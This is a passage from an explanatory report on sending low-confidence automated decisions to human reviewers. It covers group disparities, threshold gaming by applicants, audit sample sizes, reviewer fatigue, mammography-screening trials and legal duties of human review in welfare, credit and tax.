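The overall error rate is still 1%, so the office's report looks as good as before. But a job changer is about 39 times as likely as anyone else in the confident group to get a wrong decision, and would be better off if officials reviewed every file. Once the office knows this, it can send all 2,000 job changers' files to officials, whatever their scores. At thirty minutes each, the reviews would take 1,000 hours and remove 224 errors. Spending the same hours on the doubtful cases would remove only about 175.

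In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested models on five collections of images and texts. Average accuracy rose as the models declined more cases, but the groups the models served worst gained least. When a model that compared pairs of sentences declined half its cases, accuracy on the rest rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group and only from 65% to 75% for the worst. When a model identified hair colour in photographs, accuracy for the worst group fell as it declined more cases, because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

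Misleading shortcuts explain many of these errors. Doctors often treat fluid around the lungs with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without a tube, who may be the ones nobody has treated. Jones and colleagues found that letting the model decline cases helped every group when they first trained it to be about equally accurate for all of them. That training requires the developer to know who belongs to which group.

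A trigger can also send too many of a group's cases to people. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that a confidence threshold makes a system decline to decide most often for the smallest subgroups, which tend to be minorities. Review may protect them from the machine's errors, but it also has drawbacks. In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues describe loan applicants from under-represented groups who wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual loan officers. They argue that this may be unlawful discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, even though the threshold is formally neutral.

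Sargeant and colleagues examine systems that advise a human decision-maker but withhold uncertain advice. They think showing the advice with a yellow warning flag is legally safer, but leave open whether it leads to better decisions. Their proposal suits an office where people decide every case, but it doesn't cover how an office that uses calibrated escalation should handle the longer queue.

An office that reports only error rates can miss that some groups' cases are sent to review more often than others'. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), which tests image-recognition models, notes that a group's error rate may look low because the model declined to classify most of that group's cases. The office should therefore report the share of each group's cases that were decided automatically, next to the group's error rate.

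Correcting the scores may be illegal. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 loans from an American online platform that approves and prices loans without human intervention. Loans to women earned an annual return of 9.1%, compared with 8.3% for men. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. They attribute the differences to scores that overestimate women's risk and underestimate that of Black borrowers, so women paid too much for their loans. Adding gender and race to the model would correct the scores, but American fair-lending law forbids it.

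The evidence for that diagnosis is partly indirect. The platform withheld its own risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a model on the same data and tested that. They also had to use estimates of race and gender, because lenders may not collect this information. An office that cannot record group membership will have similar difficulty checking whether its trigger works for each group.

### Ways around the trigger

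People change their behaviour once they know how a system decides. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a cycle in which a decision-maker publishes a model, people respond to it, and the decision-maker learns the outcomes only for those it accepts. In the benefit office, applicants might discover that irregular earnings lead to a six-week wait for an official. Some would enter a steady monthly average instead, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. The machine would then grant their claims with 99% confidence, including those of people who were not entitled.

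A sudden cluster of scores just above the threshold would be a warning sign that applicants are adjusting their answers to avoid human review. But an applicant who avoids the trigger leaves a file that looks ordinary, so the best protection is to check files at random, regardless of their answers. Keeping the exact threshold confidential also helps, although applicants can still learn from one another which answers lead to a delay.

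Organisations can also misuse the trigger. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns of "strategic abstention", where an institution cites uncertainty to defer people it would rather not serve. A landlord could send certain applicants to a human queue so slow that the flat is let before anyone reads their forms. Regulators can look for this by comparing waiting times and final results across groups. A deadline for escalated cases would make the tactic less useful.

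### Outcomes nobody sees

A bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. If the bank tests its scores only on borrowers it accepted, the test leaves out the applicants an earlier system judged riskiest. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, measured the effect in a simulation, where they knew every outcome. Testing a scoring model only on past borrowers suggested that about 1.4% of the loans it approved would default. When the model was applied to new applicants, the rate was about 21%. The gap was so large partly because the simulation assumed that 70% of applicants would default.

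Lenders can measure the problem by approving some loans at random. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) uses data from Kreditech, a German lender that granted 1,967 loans without scoring the applicants. These borrowers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of normally accepted borrowers. Such loans work like an audit sample, but they cost the lender money and can leave people with debts they can't pay. A court can't easily release defendants at random to see which of them return.

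Other records sometimes help estimate how refused cases would have turned out. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) estimates the risk of refused mortgage applicants from how they repaid credit cards, car loans and home-equity credit. More than 90% of the applicants had at least one loan on their credit report. The estimate is imperfect because someone who paid a small card bill might still have defaulted on a mortgage.

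*Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a lender knows the outcomes for 25% of applicants, half of whom repaid. One model predicts that everyone will repay and another that nobody will. The two models are equally accurate on the lender's records, however many it collects. But the first is much better if all the other applicants would have repaid, and the second is much better if none would have.

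Mansouri's method requires the lender to state how different the hidden cases could be. If half of the comparable accepted borrowers repaid, and the odds of repayment among refused applicants could be up to twice as high or half as high, then between a third and two-thirds of the refused applicants would have repaid. The lender can then look for the missing outcomes that would narrow such a range most. In tests on loans with known repayments, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes this way removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty about the model's largest errors, compared with 16% for random recovery. The method works only where an outcome exists to recover, for example when a patient received later treatment at another hospital.

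A benefit office can check its refusals better than a bank can. An official can investigate a refused claim and establish whether the applicant was entitled to the benefit without paying it first. The office lacks this information only because nobody has spent the time to find out. A reviewer can give a second opinion on a refused loan, but still doesn't know whether the applicant would have repaid it.

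An escalation rule can also stop a system from correcting itself. In the setting Saketos and colleagues studied, the system learned the right answer only when it sent a question to an expert. If it overestimated its accuracy at some confidence level early on, it stopped sending those questions and never corrected the estimate. In 100 runs on one set of mathematics problems, a system that relied on its early estimates had a loss between 11 and 10,658 units higher than an ideal policy's. The runs that sent the fewest questions to experts tended to have the highest losses. The remedy was to assume low accuracy at each confidence level until experts had checked enough answers.

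### What escalation does to reviewers

Most deferral methods assume that people are equally reliable whatever cases they receive. To test this, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, first examined which cases three standard methods send to people. On chest X-rays, where the rarer class made up 3% of the training data, the methods deferred 38% to 48% of that class but about 10% of all cases. With online posts, making one class rarer in the training data raised its share of the deferred cases from about half to about 90%.

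Next, 226 people sorted 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. One group received equal numbers of each type. For the other two groups, 90% of the images were of one type. Nobody learned during the task whether their answers were right.

Average accuracy was 75% in the balanced group and about 65% in the others, and people did worst on whichever type was more common. When nine in ten images were smooth, participants classified 62% of the smooth ones correctly, compared with 72% in the balanced group and 79% when smooth images were rare. This is the opposite of the usual problem in baggage screening, where people overlook rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times. Their analysis of these streaks was exploratory, so this explanation is less certain than the loss of accuracy.

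A similar effect could occur in a benefit office if most doubtful files were proposed refusals. An official who had correctly confirmed 15 refusals in a row might grant the next claim because yet another refusal seemed wrong. The experiment's participants were laypeople looking at galaxies, so the size of the effect may not carry over to officials. The office could warn reviewers that most of the doubtful files are proposed refusals. It could also add to the queue a random sample of files the system had marked as clear-cut, which it needs for an audit anyway, though the experiment did not test whether this would help.

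Reviewers also tire. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. In the benefit example, if an official's error rate rose from 5% to 10% by noon, the cost-based threshold would fall from 0.93 to 0.88. A file with a score of 0.90 would then go to an official at 9 a.m. but not at noon.

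Mou and colleagues built a system that learns how an expert's accuracy usually changes over time, tracks recent mistakes and defers less when the expert becomes less reliable. They tested it on image labelling with simulated experts whose accuracy followed the records of three real annotators. Compared with a method that ignored time, it raised accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7%, from 91.5% to 93.7% and from 93.9% to 94.8%. Replaying the annotators' real answers produced similar gains, although the smallest could have been due to chance.

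Most of the improvement came from knowing the usual pattern, since removing all feedback about recent mistakes reduced performance by at most 0.4 percentage points. An office might gain much of the benefit by scheduling difficult files for the morning. In the medical test, the researchers simulated the radiologist and exaggerated the decline, so it is weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain. They also point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert has recovered. Rest breaks avoid another problem they warn about, which is that giving the machine more cases reduces human oversight if the machine itself is wrong.

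Overload changes the threshold too. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy defers a case to experts when the machine's accuracy falls below a threshold, and that this threshold drops as the experts' queue grows, because each new case delays others. In one simulation, when experts had a 20% chance of finishing a case in each round, the threshold averaged 0.27 and 77% of final answers were right. When experts finished every case immediately, the threshold was 0.875 and 99% of answers were right. The experts never made mistakes, so the loss of accuracy came entirely from the shortage of time.

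Methods that ignored the queue did worse. With medical questions and the slowest experts, they kept the queue full 41% to 56% of the time, and their extra cost was more than 200 times that of the best queue-aware method.

In the benefit office, suppose a backlog raises the full cost of one more review from €40 to €260, including the harm to others who have to wait. The threshold falls from 0.93 to 0.82, so the machine refuses the warehouse worker at 83% confidence without a review. She would have had one if fewer people had applied that month. Supporters of escalation can reply that a shorter queue helps applicants who need money for rent. A critic can answer that the office has let a staffing shortage determine who gets a human reviewer, and that the confidence score does not show this.

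### How large an audit sample must be

An audit sample can detect all of these hidden errors if the auditors can establish the right answer. Suppose officials fully review n randomly chosen confident cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance that they find no errors is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of cases contain errors, the chance of finding none in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An office that finds no errors in such a sample can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. For low error rates, dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper limit.

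| Error rate the office wants to rule out | Random cases needed if none is wrong | Time at thirty minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 42 | 21 hours |
| 1% | about 300 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 1,500 hours |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 15,000 hours |

Detecting rare errors requires large samples. An error rate of 0.1% in the confident group would affect 80 people each year, but a random sample of 300 cases from that group would contain none of these errors about three times in four.

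An office with a true error rate of 1% will typically find about three errors in 300 cases. Based on that result, the true rate could be as high as about 2.6%. The office can therefore rule out 7%, the point at which universal review leaves fewer errors in total, but it can't show that the rate is below 2%, where people in the confident group would no longer benefit from six-minute reviews. With ten errors in 1,000 cases, the upper limit falls to about 1.7%, below the 2% threshold.

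These figures assume that auditors catch every error. If they catch only 60%, like the officials with thirty minutes per file, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows only that the true rate is below about 1.7%. The office can plant errors to help estimate how many its auditors miss.

Small groups are harder to check. A random sample of 300 confident cases would include only seven or eight of the people who recently changed jobs. The machine gets 20% of their cases wrong, but there is a 22% chance that the sample would contain none of those errors. The office would have to review about 12,000 random cases to include 300 job changers, which would take 6,000 hours. Drawing 300 cases directly from that group would take 150 hours, but only an office that already suspects a problem would know to do it.

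Checking many groups also raises the chance that at least one will show no errors by luck. If the machine had a 1% error rate in each of 20 groups, and the office reviewed 300 cases from each, that chance would be 63%. To keep it below 5%, the office would need about 600 cases per group, or 12,000 in all. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* adds that fairness checks usually cover only broad groups and can miss differences within them. For example, results might be good for women as a whole but bad for women with two part-time jobs.

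Some groups are too small for any sample to show that their error rate is low. If only 40 applicants a year have a particular work history, reviewing all of them without finding an error would rule out only error rates above about 7%. The office could instead send all 40 files to an official before deciding them, which would take 20 hours.

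## Breast-cancer screening: a trial of leaving low-risk cases to the machine

Breast-cancer screening allows calibrated escalation to be tested on real cases, under strict rules about who must look at each one. Health services invite women without symptoms for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, every two or three years. Radiologists report the result as normal or recall the woman for further tests. About 97% of mammograms are normal, according to Vara, a Berlin company that sells software for reading them, so radiologists spend most of their time confirming normal results.

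### Double reading and the rules that require it

Double reading lets each of two radiologists catch cancers the other might miss. European guidelines recommend it, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) describes it as standard practice in European programmes. It goes further than ordinary per-case review because two people examine every case, including the great majority with a favourable result.

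In Germany, double reading is binding law, whereas a guideline leaves room for exceptions. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) decides what Germany's public health insurers cover, and section 16 of its *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026) requires two doctors to read each image independently, at different times or in different places, without knowing each other's findings. If they disagree, they settle the result in a conference with the doctor who runs the programme. A reform under discussion in July 2026 would lower the starting age from 50 to 45, adding to the workload, but would keep the two-doctor rule.

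The German radiation-protection ordinance *Verordnung über die Zulässigkeit der Anwendung von Röntgenstrahlung zur Früherkennung von Brustkrebs* (Bundesministerium für Umwelt, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit, 2018) permits X-rays for screening only if two qualified people read each image independently, or if the programme follows the G-BA's directive, which requires the same. A German centre that let software clear mammograms alone would therefore lose its legal basis for taking the X-ray.

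German law also normally requires each reader to read the images of at least 5,000 women a year and assess an annual set of test cases. A reader with serious failings has to repeat the test, and loses the licence to take part after failing again. Every six months, readers learn what share of their findings were false alarms or missed cancers. The test cases resemble the planted errors that a benefit office could use to test its officials, but here the law requires the test and penalises failure.

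In comments on a draft amendment to the ordinance, the impartial members of the G-BA (2025) mention AI as a possible addition to double reading, and expect the environment ministry to consider whether it needs a scientific assessment. Outside the national programme, a regional scheme called QuaMaDi has allowed AI to do the second reading since July 2025, according to the insurer AOK (2025).

### What regulators have cleared

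Product regulators have moved faster. Femtech Insider reported that in October 2025 Vara announced a CE mark, which allows a product onto the EU market, for software that acts as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026 Vara announced another for *autonomous triage*, in which the software reports examinations it classes as clearly normal and no radiologist reads them. At least one radiologist must read each of the remaining examinations. The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* notes that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed similar autonomy in eye medicine in 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR to detect diabetic eye disease with no clinician interpreting the result.

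"Triage" often means something much weaker. *FDA Clears AI-Powered Triage Platform for Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (Hall, 2026) describes software that the FDA cleared in February 2026. It moves suspicious breast scans up the radiologist's list but does not give any patient the all-clear.

A CE mark doesn't change national rules on who must read a mammogram. Vara's product is on sale across Europe, but the current directive does not allow its autonomous mode in the screening programme of the company's home country.

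The certificate also depends on monitoring. Vara's system tracks changes in the X-ray equipment, daily performance, and rates of cancer detection and recall at each site. If these measures move outside set limits, the system can stop autonomous triage there and return all examinations to radiologists, according to TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026).

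### The AITIC trial

Researchers in Córdoba, Spain, had by then tested autonomous triage with a different product, Transpara. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the AITIC trial in *Nature Medicine* in March as *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Between March 2022 and January 2024, 31,301 women had a routine examination, and the researchers assessed each examination in two ways. In the standard approach, two radiologists read it without AI. In the AI approach, Transpara first placed it in a risk category from 1 to 10. Examinations in categories 1 to 7 automatically received a normal result, and two radiologists read the rest with Transpara's help.

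OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, a summary for cancer specialists, gives the detailed results.

| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
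| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Recalls that led to a cancer diagnosis | 13.19% | 13.23% |

The AI strategy cut the number of readings by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%). It also recalled 14.8% more women. The researchers had decided in advance that they would accept results up to 5% worse on either measure, so the AI strategy met the limit for detection but not for recalls.

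The higher recall rate means that roughly 190 more women have a false alarm, while 30 more cancers are found. False alarms cause lasting anxiety and unnecessary biopsies. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites American data in which 77% of women returned for screening after a correct normal result, but only 61% did after a false alarm that led to early follow-up.

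The machine could only clear the cases it handled alone, so all the extra recalls and extra cancers came from examinations that radiologists read with AI support. The trial both removed radiologists from the low-risk cases and gave them AI support for the others. The radiologists also had a different mix of cases, in which about 2% of women had a known cancer, compared with 0.8% of all the women screened. The results can't show how much of the improvement came from each change.

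A fairer comparison for the AI strategy would be radiologists using the same tool and still reading every case. That design might have found up to 11 more cancers, the number that the standard readers caught among the cases the AI cleared. It would have required 39,834 more readings, or about 3,600 for each of the 11. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) cites a British average of 59 seconds a reading, which works out to about 60 hours of work per additional cancer. The figure is probably higher for the newer scans that some of the Spanish women had. By the same measure, standard double reading took about five hours per cancer.

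Eleven cancers is the maximum for this comparison, because radiologists who knew that the program had rated an image as low-risk might have dismissed some of them. A health service with plenty of radiologists could still reasonably spend 60 hours of their time to find one cancer. Where patients with symptoms are waiting for scan results, spending those hours on their scans might do more good.

### Cancers in the machine-cleared group

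The two strategies together found 252 cancers. Both found 174 of them, the AI strategy alone found 54, and the standard strategy alone found 24. Of the 24 that the AI strategy missed, the program had cleared 11, and radiologists working with the program's help had missed the other 13 or judged them harmless.

The 11 known cancers among the 19,917 examinations the machine cleared amount to about one in 1,800. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere between about one in 1,000 and one in 3,600. Among the examinations the machine sent to radiologists, about one in 47 involved a known cancer, so the score clearly separated low-risk women from the others. That separation is a better test than accuracy, because so few women have cancer that a machine clearing everyone would also have been right more than 99% of the time.

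Nine of the 11 cancers were in women who had tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast, although these women made up less than half of the cleared group. The known error rate was about one in 1,000 for tomosynthesis and one in 5,400 for ordinary digital mammography. The machine may be worse at reading layered images, or radiologists may see more in them and so find more of the machine's mistakes.

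The trial could count these cancers only because of its *paired design*, in which both strategies apply to the same woman. In effect, two radiologists audited every automated decision. The design also protected the women, since those whose cancer the machine missed could still be recalled under the standard strategy. It also meant that the strategies' results couldn't differ because one group of women was healthier.

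The paired design misses any cancer that both the machine and the radiologists overlooked. Some of these become *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal result and before the next scheduled screening. Longer follow-up could add such cases to the 11, but it couldn't show a separate interval-cancer rate for each strategy. If either strategy found a woman's cancer, she went on to further tests, so nobody can observe what would have happened to her under the other strategy.

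Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, show how many cancers can be among the examinations a model clears. They applied a different risk model to 114,229 past American mammograms with at least a year of follow-up. At one threshold, the model would have cleared 75% of examinations, including 223 with cancer. Radiologists had caught 141 of those cancers and missed 82. At a stricter threshold, it would have cleared 36%, including 49 with cancer, and radiologists had caught 30 of those.

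They calculate the gross rate from all the cancers that the machine cleared, and the net rate from only those that radiologists would have caught. The net rate measures the harm that automation adds, because a woman whose cancer radiologists would also have missed is no worse off when a machine clears her. But a woman deciding how far to rely on a normal result needs the gross rate. If the American proportions held in Córdoba, the 11 known cancers would imply a total of 17 or 18, though this is only a rough guide because Spain uses two readers for each image and screens less often.

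Bernstein and colleagues also calculate when automation would not increase the total number of missed cancers. At the stricter threshold, radiologists would have to find 30% of the cancers they used to miss among the remaining cases, which would offset the 30 missed through automation. They chose the 30% figure for illustration. The Spanish trial found more cancers than it lost, but its radiologists had AI support as well as a shorter list.

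### MASAI: a human reader for every image

A higher detection rate at screening does not necessarily mean that fewer cancers are missed. In Córdoba, the AI strategy found 35% more early, non-invasive cancers but only about 10% more invasive ones. Some cancers found at screening would never have caused symptoms, and treating them does harm. A trial that follows women for years can show whether the extra detection reduces the number of cancers that appear later.

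The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, the program gave each examination a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. At least one radiologist therefore looked at every woman's images before she received a result.

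An early analysis found 44% fewer readings in the AI group, and another found 29% more cancers. Over the following two years, doctors diagnosed 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a rate 12% lower with AI. The researchers announced this as a reduction, but HealthDay reports a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the improvement could be due to chance. The trial does show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse by this measure.

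Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the additional cancers would evidently not have appeared within two years. Some may have appeared later and others never, so the Spanish trial's 15% increase in detection doesn't mean that 15% fewer women were harmed by a missed cancer.

MASAI is good evidence for using scores to decide how much human attention each case gets, with a person still reviewing every case. Jessie Gommers, the first author, says the study doesn't support replacing health professionals, because at least one radiologist must still read each image. The trial's interval-cancer results can't be transferred to a system that leaves most images unread.

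If the Spanish programme had given each low-risk examination one reader, it would have saved about 32% of readings instead of 64%. The value of keeping that reader depends on how many cancers a single radiologist finds among such cases. Kristina Lång, the Swedish team's lead author, told AuntMinnie in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the team plans to run its program on the control group's images and compare performance in low-risk and high-risk examinations.

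### What PRAIM and GEMINI add

The PRAIM study included more than 460,000 women at 12 German sites and is the main published evidence behind Vara's certificate. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, the software labelled an examination normal or suspicious only when its confidence was high, and otherwise gave no prediction. Radiologists who used the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women.

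But PRAIM tested double reading with AI support. Radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and MedTech Dive notes that Vara funded the study. The Spanish trial did leave some examinations unread by radiologists, but it used a competitor's product. Neither study measures what happens when Vara's software clears mammograms on its own.

GEMINI, the British study by de Vries and colleagues, covered 10,889 women in Aberdeen and compared 17 ways of using AI. In one simulated arrangement, AI replaced the second reader only when both it and the first reader found no need for a recall. This would have cut the workload by 37% and recalls by 12% while finding every cancer that routine reading found. The simulation assumed that radiologists would read the same way if the arrangement were in use.

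The researchers also used the machine to check human readings. Whenever it flagged an examination that two readers had passed as normal, radiologists looked again. They reviewed 1,345 cases, recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. Seven of these were invasive, and four of the 11 had already been through an extra review. An office could likewise review a human decision whenever a machine's result differs from it.

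Radiologists' most common reason for not recalling a flagged case was that the images showed no notable change from earlier ones, which made the machine's warning easy to dismiss.

In GEMINI, the software rejected about 10% of the examinations it received because they fell outside its intended use, and a computer fault prevented images from another 4,992 women from reaching it. Every woman still received a result because people were reading all the images. An autonomous system would need a rule that sends a radiologist any examination the software has not properly assessed.

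### When the machine gives only good news

In the Spanish trial, the machine could classify a woman's result as normal without a radiologist, but only radiologists could recall her. A law that reserves adverse decisions for people would allow this, because a recall is the unwelcome result. Yet an error in the automated decision can do more harm, since a woman with an undetected cancer may lose the chance of early treatment, while a woman with a false alarm has to go through further tests.

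Human review on request wouldn't help much either, because a woman wrongly given a normal result may learn of the mistake only when she finds a lump. German law avoids this problem because its two-doctor rule applies whatever the result.

Routine monitoring can also miss such errors. Suppose a programme using the Spanish system screens 10,000 women a year and finds 73 cancers. If a change in equipment tripled the number of cancers the machine wrongly cleared, from about 3.5 to 10.5, the number found would drop to about 66. Chance alone can change a total of 73 by 17 in either direction, so the detection rate probably wouldn't reveal the fault, though a sudden shift in the scores might.

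Reading a random sample of cleared images would give more direct evidence. At a rate of one cancer in 1,800 images, radiologists would have to read about 5,400 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. With two readers each spending 59 seconds per image, that would take about 180 hours, more than a quarter of the time the Spanish trial saved. Elías-Cabot and colleagues, quoted in Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting*, consider automated image-quality checks and continuous monitoring of the AI necessary before any programme adopts such a system.

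### What carries over to credit, welfare and employment

Screening provides unusually good evidence of error. A biopsy can confirm or rule out cancer after a recall, and interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one is due, reveal many wrong all-clears. Refused loans, denied benefits and dismissals rarely produce such evidence. Nobody can observe, for example, how a dismissed employee would have performed if they had stayed.

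The task is also fairly stable, since cancer looks much the same from one year to the next. Even so, the University of St. Gallen's *New Publication in Insights into Imaging* (2026) reports that a commercial program performed very differently on three makes of mammography equipment. With a single threshold for all three, screening was notably worse than with two human readers, and separate thresholds only partly solved the problem. Benefit rules, lending conditions and jobs change more than the appearance of cancer, so an office making decisions in those areas has more reason to doubt that last year's error rate still holds.

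People also largely agree on what counts as an error in screening, although they may disagree about finding cancers that would never have caused harm. Pleas for mercy or exceptional circumstances don't change whether a woman has cancer. The case for a human decision is therefore weaker than in a dispute about a dismissal, where a manager and a worker may accept the same record of lateness but disagree about whether it justifies losing the job.

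The closest counterpart in welfare would be an office that automatically grants the clearest claims and has two officials examine the rest. The Spanish results are somewhat encouraging for that design, but not for automatic refusals like the warehouse worker's, because the trial never let the machine make the decision that a person would want to contest.

A benefit office could copy the trial's method even where it can't rely on the results. Officials would still decide every claim, while the machine separately recorded which claims it would have decided alone. Experienced staff would then investigate each disagreement, along with a random sample of the cases where the official and the machine agreed. The office would save no time until its own trial ended. A bank or an employer could run the same comparison, but for refused loans and dismissals it would show only how often people and software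 disagree, not which was right.

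## How much automation each kind of legal duty leaves room for

A benefit office that copied the Spanish trial's method would learn how many claims its machine could decide alone, but the law determines how many the office is allowed to automate. The office might have no duty to involve a person in individual cases, or it might have to provide one on request, for every refusal, or for every decision.

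In an example with invented figures, an office again has 100,000 cases a year and 10,000 hours of reviewer time. The machine's confidence is low in 20,000 cases, and officials review all of these regardless of what the law requires. Of the other 80,000, the machine would approve 60,000 and refuse 20,000.

| Duty | Cases a person reviews | Cases no person sees | Minutes per reviewed case | Hours needed for 30 minutes each |
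|---|---|---|---|---|
| None in individual cases | 20,000 | 80% | 30 | 10,000 |
| A person on request, if 5% of people refused automatically appeal | 21,000 | 79% | About 29 | 10,500 |
| A person for every refusal | 40,000 | 60% | 15 | 20,000 |
| A person for every decision | 100,000 | 0% | 6 | 50,000 |

Review on request takes very little of officials' time. Handling the 1,000 appeals leaves them about a minute and a half less for each doubtful case. Even if half the people who received automatic refusals appealed, officials would still have 20 minutes per case.

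The cost of reviewing every refusal depends on how often the machine refuses. If R is the number of confident refusals and a is the share of them that reach a person, the minutes available for each reviewed case are

600,000/(20,000 + aR)

A duty to review every refusal makes a equal to 1. With 5,000 confident refusals, officials have 24 minutes per case. An employer that rejects most applicants might have 60,000, which leaves seven and a half minutes per case and makes the duty almost as demanding as one that covers every decision.

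### Dividing reviewers' time

If the law requires a person to be involved in every decision, the machine can't decide any case alone, but the office can still use confidence scores to divide its reviewers' time. For example, officials could spend three minutes on each of 80,000 high-confidence cases and 18 minutes on each of 20,000 low-confidence ones, which would take 4,000 and 6,000 hours respectively.

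In the earlier example, longer reviews caught more of the machine's errors but also wrongly reversed more of its correct results. If both rates rise steadily with review time, a three-minute review catches 12.5% of errors and wrongly reverses 0.25% of correct results, while an 18-minute review catches 42.5% and wrongly reverses 0.75%.

| How the office spends its 10,000 hours | Errors in confident cases | Errors in doubtful cases | Total |
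|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes on every case | 996 | 2,484 | 3,480 |
| Three minutes on confident cases, 18 on doubtful ones | 898 | 1,966 | 2,864 |
| Thirty minutes on doubtful cases only | 800 | 1,448 | 2,248 |

Dividing the time this way gives the office half the improvement it would get from full escalation, without automating any decisions. The figure is exactly half because of the assumption of steady growth. If officials found most of the errors they would catch within the first few minutes, they would gain less by moving time to the doubtful cases.

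An office with a duty to review every refusal can do the same, for example by spending five minutes on each confident refusal and 25 on each doubtful case. Suppose the machine is wrong in 1% of its confident refusals, wrongly refusing 200 people. A five-minute review would correct about 42 of those refusals. It would also turn about 83 correct refusals into wrongful approvals, and taking five minutes from each doubtful case would leave 216 more errors there. If more than a fifth of those 216 were wrongful refusals, the duty would leave more wrongful refusals than escalation does, even though it is meant to protect people from them. The office could avoid this by paying for another 1,667 hours, much less than the 40,000 it would need to give every case thirty minutes.

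### When three minutes stops being meaningful

The legal tests for meaningful human involvement set no minimum time, and the time a reviewer needs depends on where the relevant information is. A radiologist can read a mammogram in about a minute because the evidence is on the screen. A benefit official can compare two income records in three minutes if both are open side by side, but can't phone a former employer and wait for an answer in that time.

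For the warehouse worker, three minutes is enough only if the official may set her file aside and return to it. If officials spent 30 minutes on one in 20 confident cases, those 4,000 files would take half of the 4,000 hours, leaving about 95 seconds for each of the other 76,000. This would use the time better than giving every file three minutes, provided that officials can tell within 95 seconds which files need longer. A productivity target that penalized officials for exceeding three minutes would remove that option and most of the justification for calling the review meaningful.

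A three-minute review can also meet the legal test and still do harm by adding more errors than it corrects. If the machine is wrong in 1% of confident cases and officials catch 12.5% of those errors, this happens when they wrongly reverse more than about one in 800 correct results. At the rate assumed above, one in 400, review raises the number of errors among confident cases from 800 to 898.

An office can test its officials by planting errors and varying the time allowed for review. If officials catch no more errors in three minutes than in twenty seconds, the extra time serves mainly to satisfy the statute. A defender of individual justice might still want the three minutes, but would have to show that officials use the time to consider the person's circumstances.

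### German tax law and its random sample

German tax law provides for a form of escalation in section 88(5) of the Fiscal Code. The rules, described earlier, combine a risk filter with a random sample, officials' own selections and regular checks of the system. *Artificial Intelligence and Taxation*, a chapter on the reform, reports that they date from 1 January 2017 and that the authorities keep the system's technical details secret.

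Chow's rule has no equivalent to the freedom to pick cases. An official who remembers an odd return from last year can ask to see this year's, even if the system finds nothing wrong with it. But officials only pick taxpayers they have some reason to think of, so the random sample is still necessary.

A filter checks each tax return for signs that the state might lose tax, such as an item the taxpayer has never declared before or a large change from the previous year. If it finds none, the tax bill can go out without any official seeing the return. If it finds some, the return is escalated to officials, who are generally expected to review only the flagged points, according to *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), an audit by the state auditors of Rhineland-Palatinate (Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz).

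This trigger protects the treasury better than it protects taxpayers. If someone forgets to claim a deduction and pays too much, there is no risk of lost tax, so the filter is unlikely to send that return to an official. A benefit office that copied the design might flag claims likely to cost it money and let wrongful refusals through without review.

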